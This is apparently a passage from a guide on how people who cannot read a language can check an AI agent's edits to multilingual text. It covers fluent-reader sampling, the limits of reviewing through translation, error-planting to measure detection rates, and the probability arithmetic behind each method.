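Editors can also review AI text before publication and still save time. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes 1,000 encyclopedia texts made with AI. Welsh editors first reviewed sample articles and found inconsistent terms and grammatical errors, which the project then fixed. Almost all the texts needed small corrections, but producing and checking them took a fraction of the time that writing them from scratch would have taken.

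Paid translators' work still needs review by other readers. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that a non-profit organization paid translators who used language models for most of the work, and that Wikipedia editors then noticed that some of the translations had introduced errors.

### Ways to review an agent's work

An overseer who can't read the language has at least three options.

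| Method | Who must know the language | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent reader checks a sample | The reader | A few hundred records | Can miss rare errors |
| The overseer reads an English translation | Nobody | Possibly the whole file | Hides many errors in spelling and grammar |
| Someone plants errors and counts how many the review finds | Whoever chooses the errors | The quality of the review | Finds no real errors by itself |

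A fluent reader is usually the best reviewer, and a small sample is enough to reveal widespread damage. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) describes an earlier audit of translated sentence pairs in English and Lombard, a language of northern Italy. Only 12% of the pairs were usable. With a sample of about 100, the true share could be from about 6% to 20%, but that estimate is precise enough to justify rejecting the data. The audit used error categories simple enough for annotators who weren't native speakers.

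Rare errors need larger samples. If an agent has damaged 1% of the records, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), fluent speakers inspected web text in 23 languages, and the number of documents they read ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on who was available. A clean result from 50 documents is much weaker evidence than one from 1,000. If an error affects 1% of documents, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including an affected document.

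At ten seconds per record, reading 300 records takes 50 minutes, so even for Fon, the shop owner would need only one reader for that time. But a reader can overlook a missing accent. If the reader notices 60% of the damage, the chance of finding any in the sample falls from 95% to about 84%. The owner can raise that chance by having a program list the rows the agent changed and drawing the sample from those.

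For larger jobs, a team can divide the sample. *IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 outputs, a 5% sample, against an LLM judge's verdicts. The paper balanced the sample across languages, models and types of harm so that the most common kind of output didn't dominate. A team could balance a sample of an agent's work across languages and families of error in the same way.

Reviewing a translation is cheaper than reviewing the original text, but it hides many of these errors because a good translation, human or machine, conveys the intended meaning and leaves out small mistakes. In these examples, the English would probably be the same before and after the error.

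| Correct text | Text after an error | Likely English for both |
|---|---|---|
| *Kipu kädessä* | *Kipu kadessa* (accents lost) | "Pain in the hand" |
| *käsi*, in a list of lemmas | *käde* (not a word) | "hand" |
| *Potilas otti lääkkeen* (all of it) | *Potilas otti lääkettä* (some of it) | "The patient took the medicine" |
| Việt Nam, composed | Việt Nam, decomposed | "Vietnam" |

The third error could matter to the Finnish clinic. The ending of the Finnish word for "medicine" can show whether the patient took all of it. English has no such ending, so the error may not show in translation. Translation is more likely to reveal an error that produces a different word. If an agent turns the Turkish *dış* ("outer") into *diş* ("tooth"), the English will probably look odd, unless the translator guesses the right word from context.

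Translation can also expose a wrong count. Most Finnish forms of *käsi* become "hand" or "hands" in English, so the clinic could translate its notes and search them again. If the Finnish search found 41 notes and the English one finds 90, something is clearly wrong. The English count wouldn't be exact either, because *käsi* can also mean "arm".

Planting errors measures how well any of these reviews works. Suppose the shop owner copies the cleaned file and has someone damage 50 names in the copy, for instance by removing accents or swapping similar letters. A reviewer who doesn't know which names were changed then checks it. If the reviewer finds 30 of the 50 planted errors and 12 real ones, the detection rate is about 60%, and the file probably contains about

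12 / 0.6 = 20

real errors, eight of which the reviewer missed. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, which would put the total between about 17 and 26.

This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A program can easily remove accents, but planting a plausible wrong lemma, such as *haapa* ("aspen") for *haava* ("wound"), takes someone who knows Finnish. That person has to prepare the set only once, and the owner can then use it to test other reviewers, including LLMs. The set needs new errors from time to time, since a reviewer who has seen it before may remember the answers.
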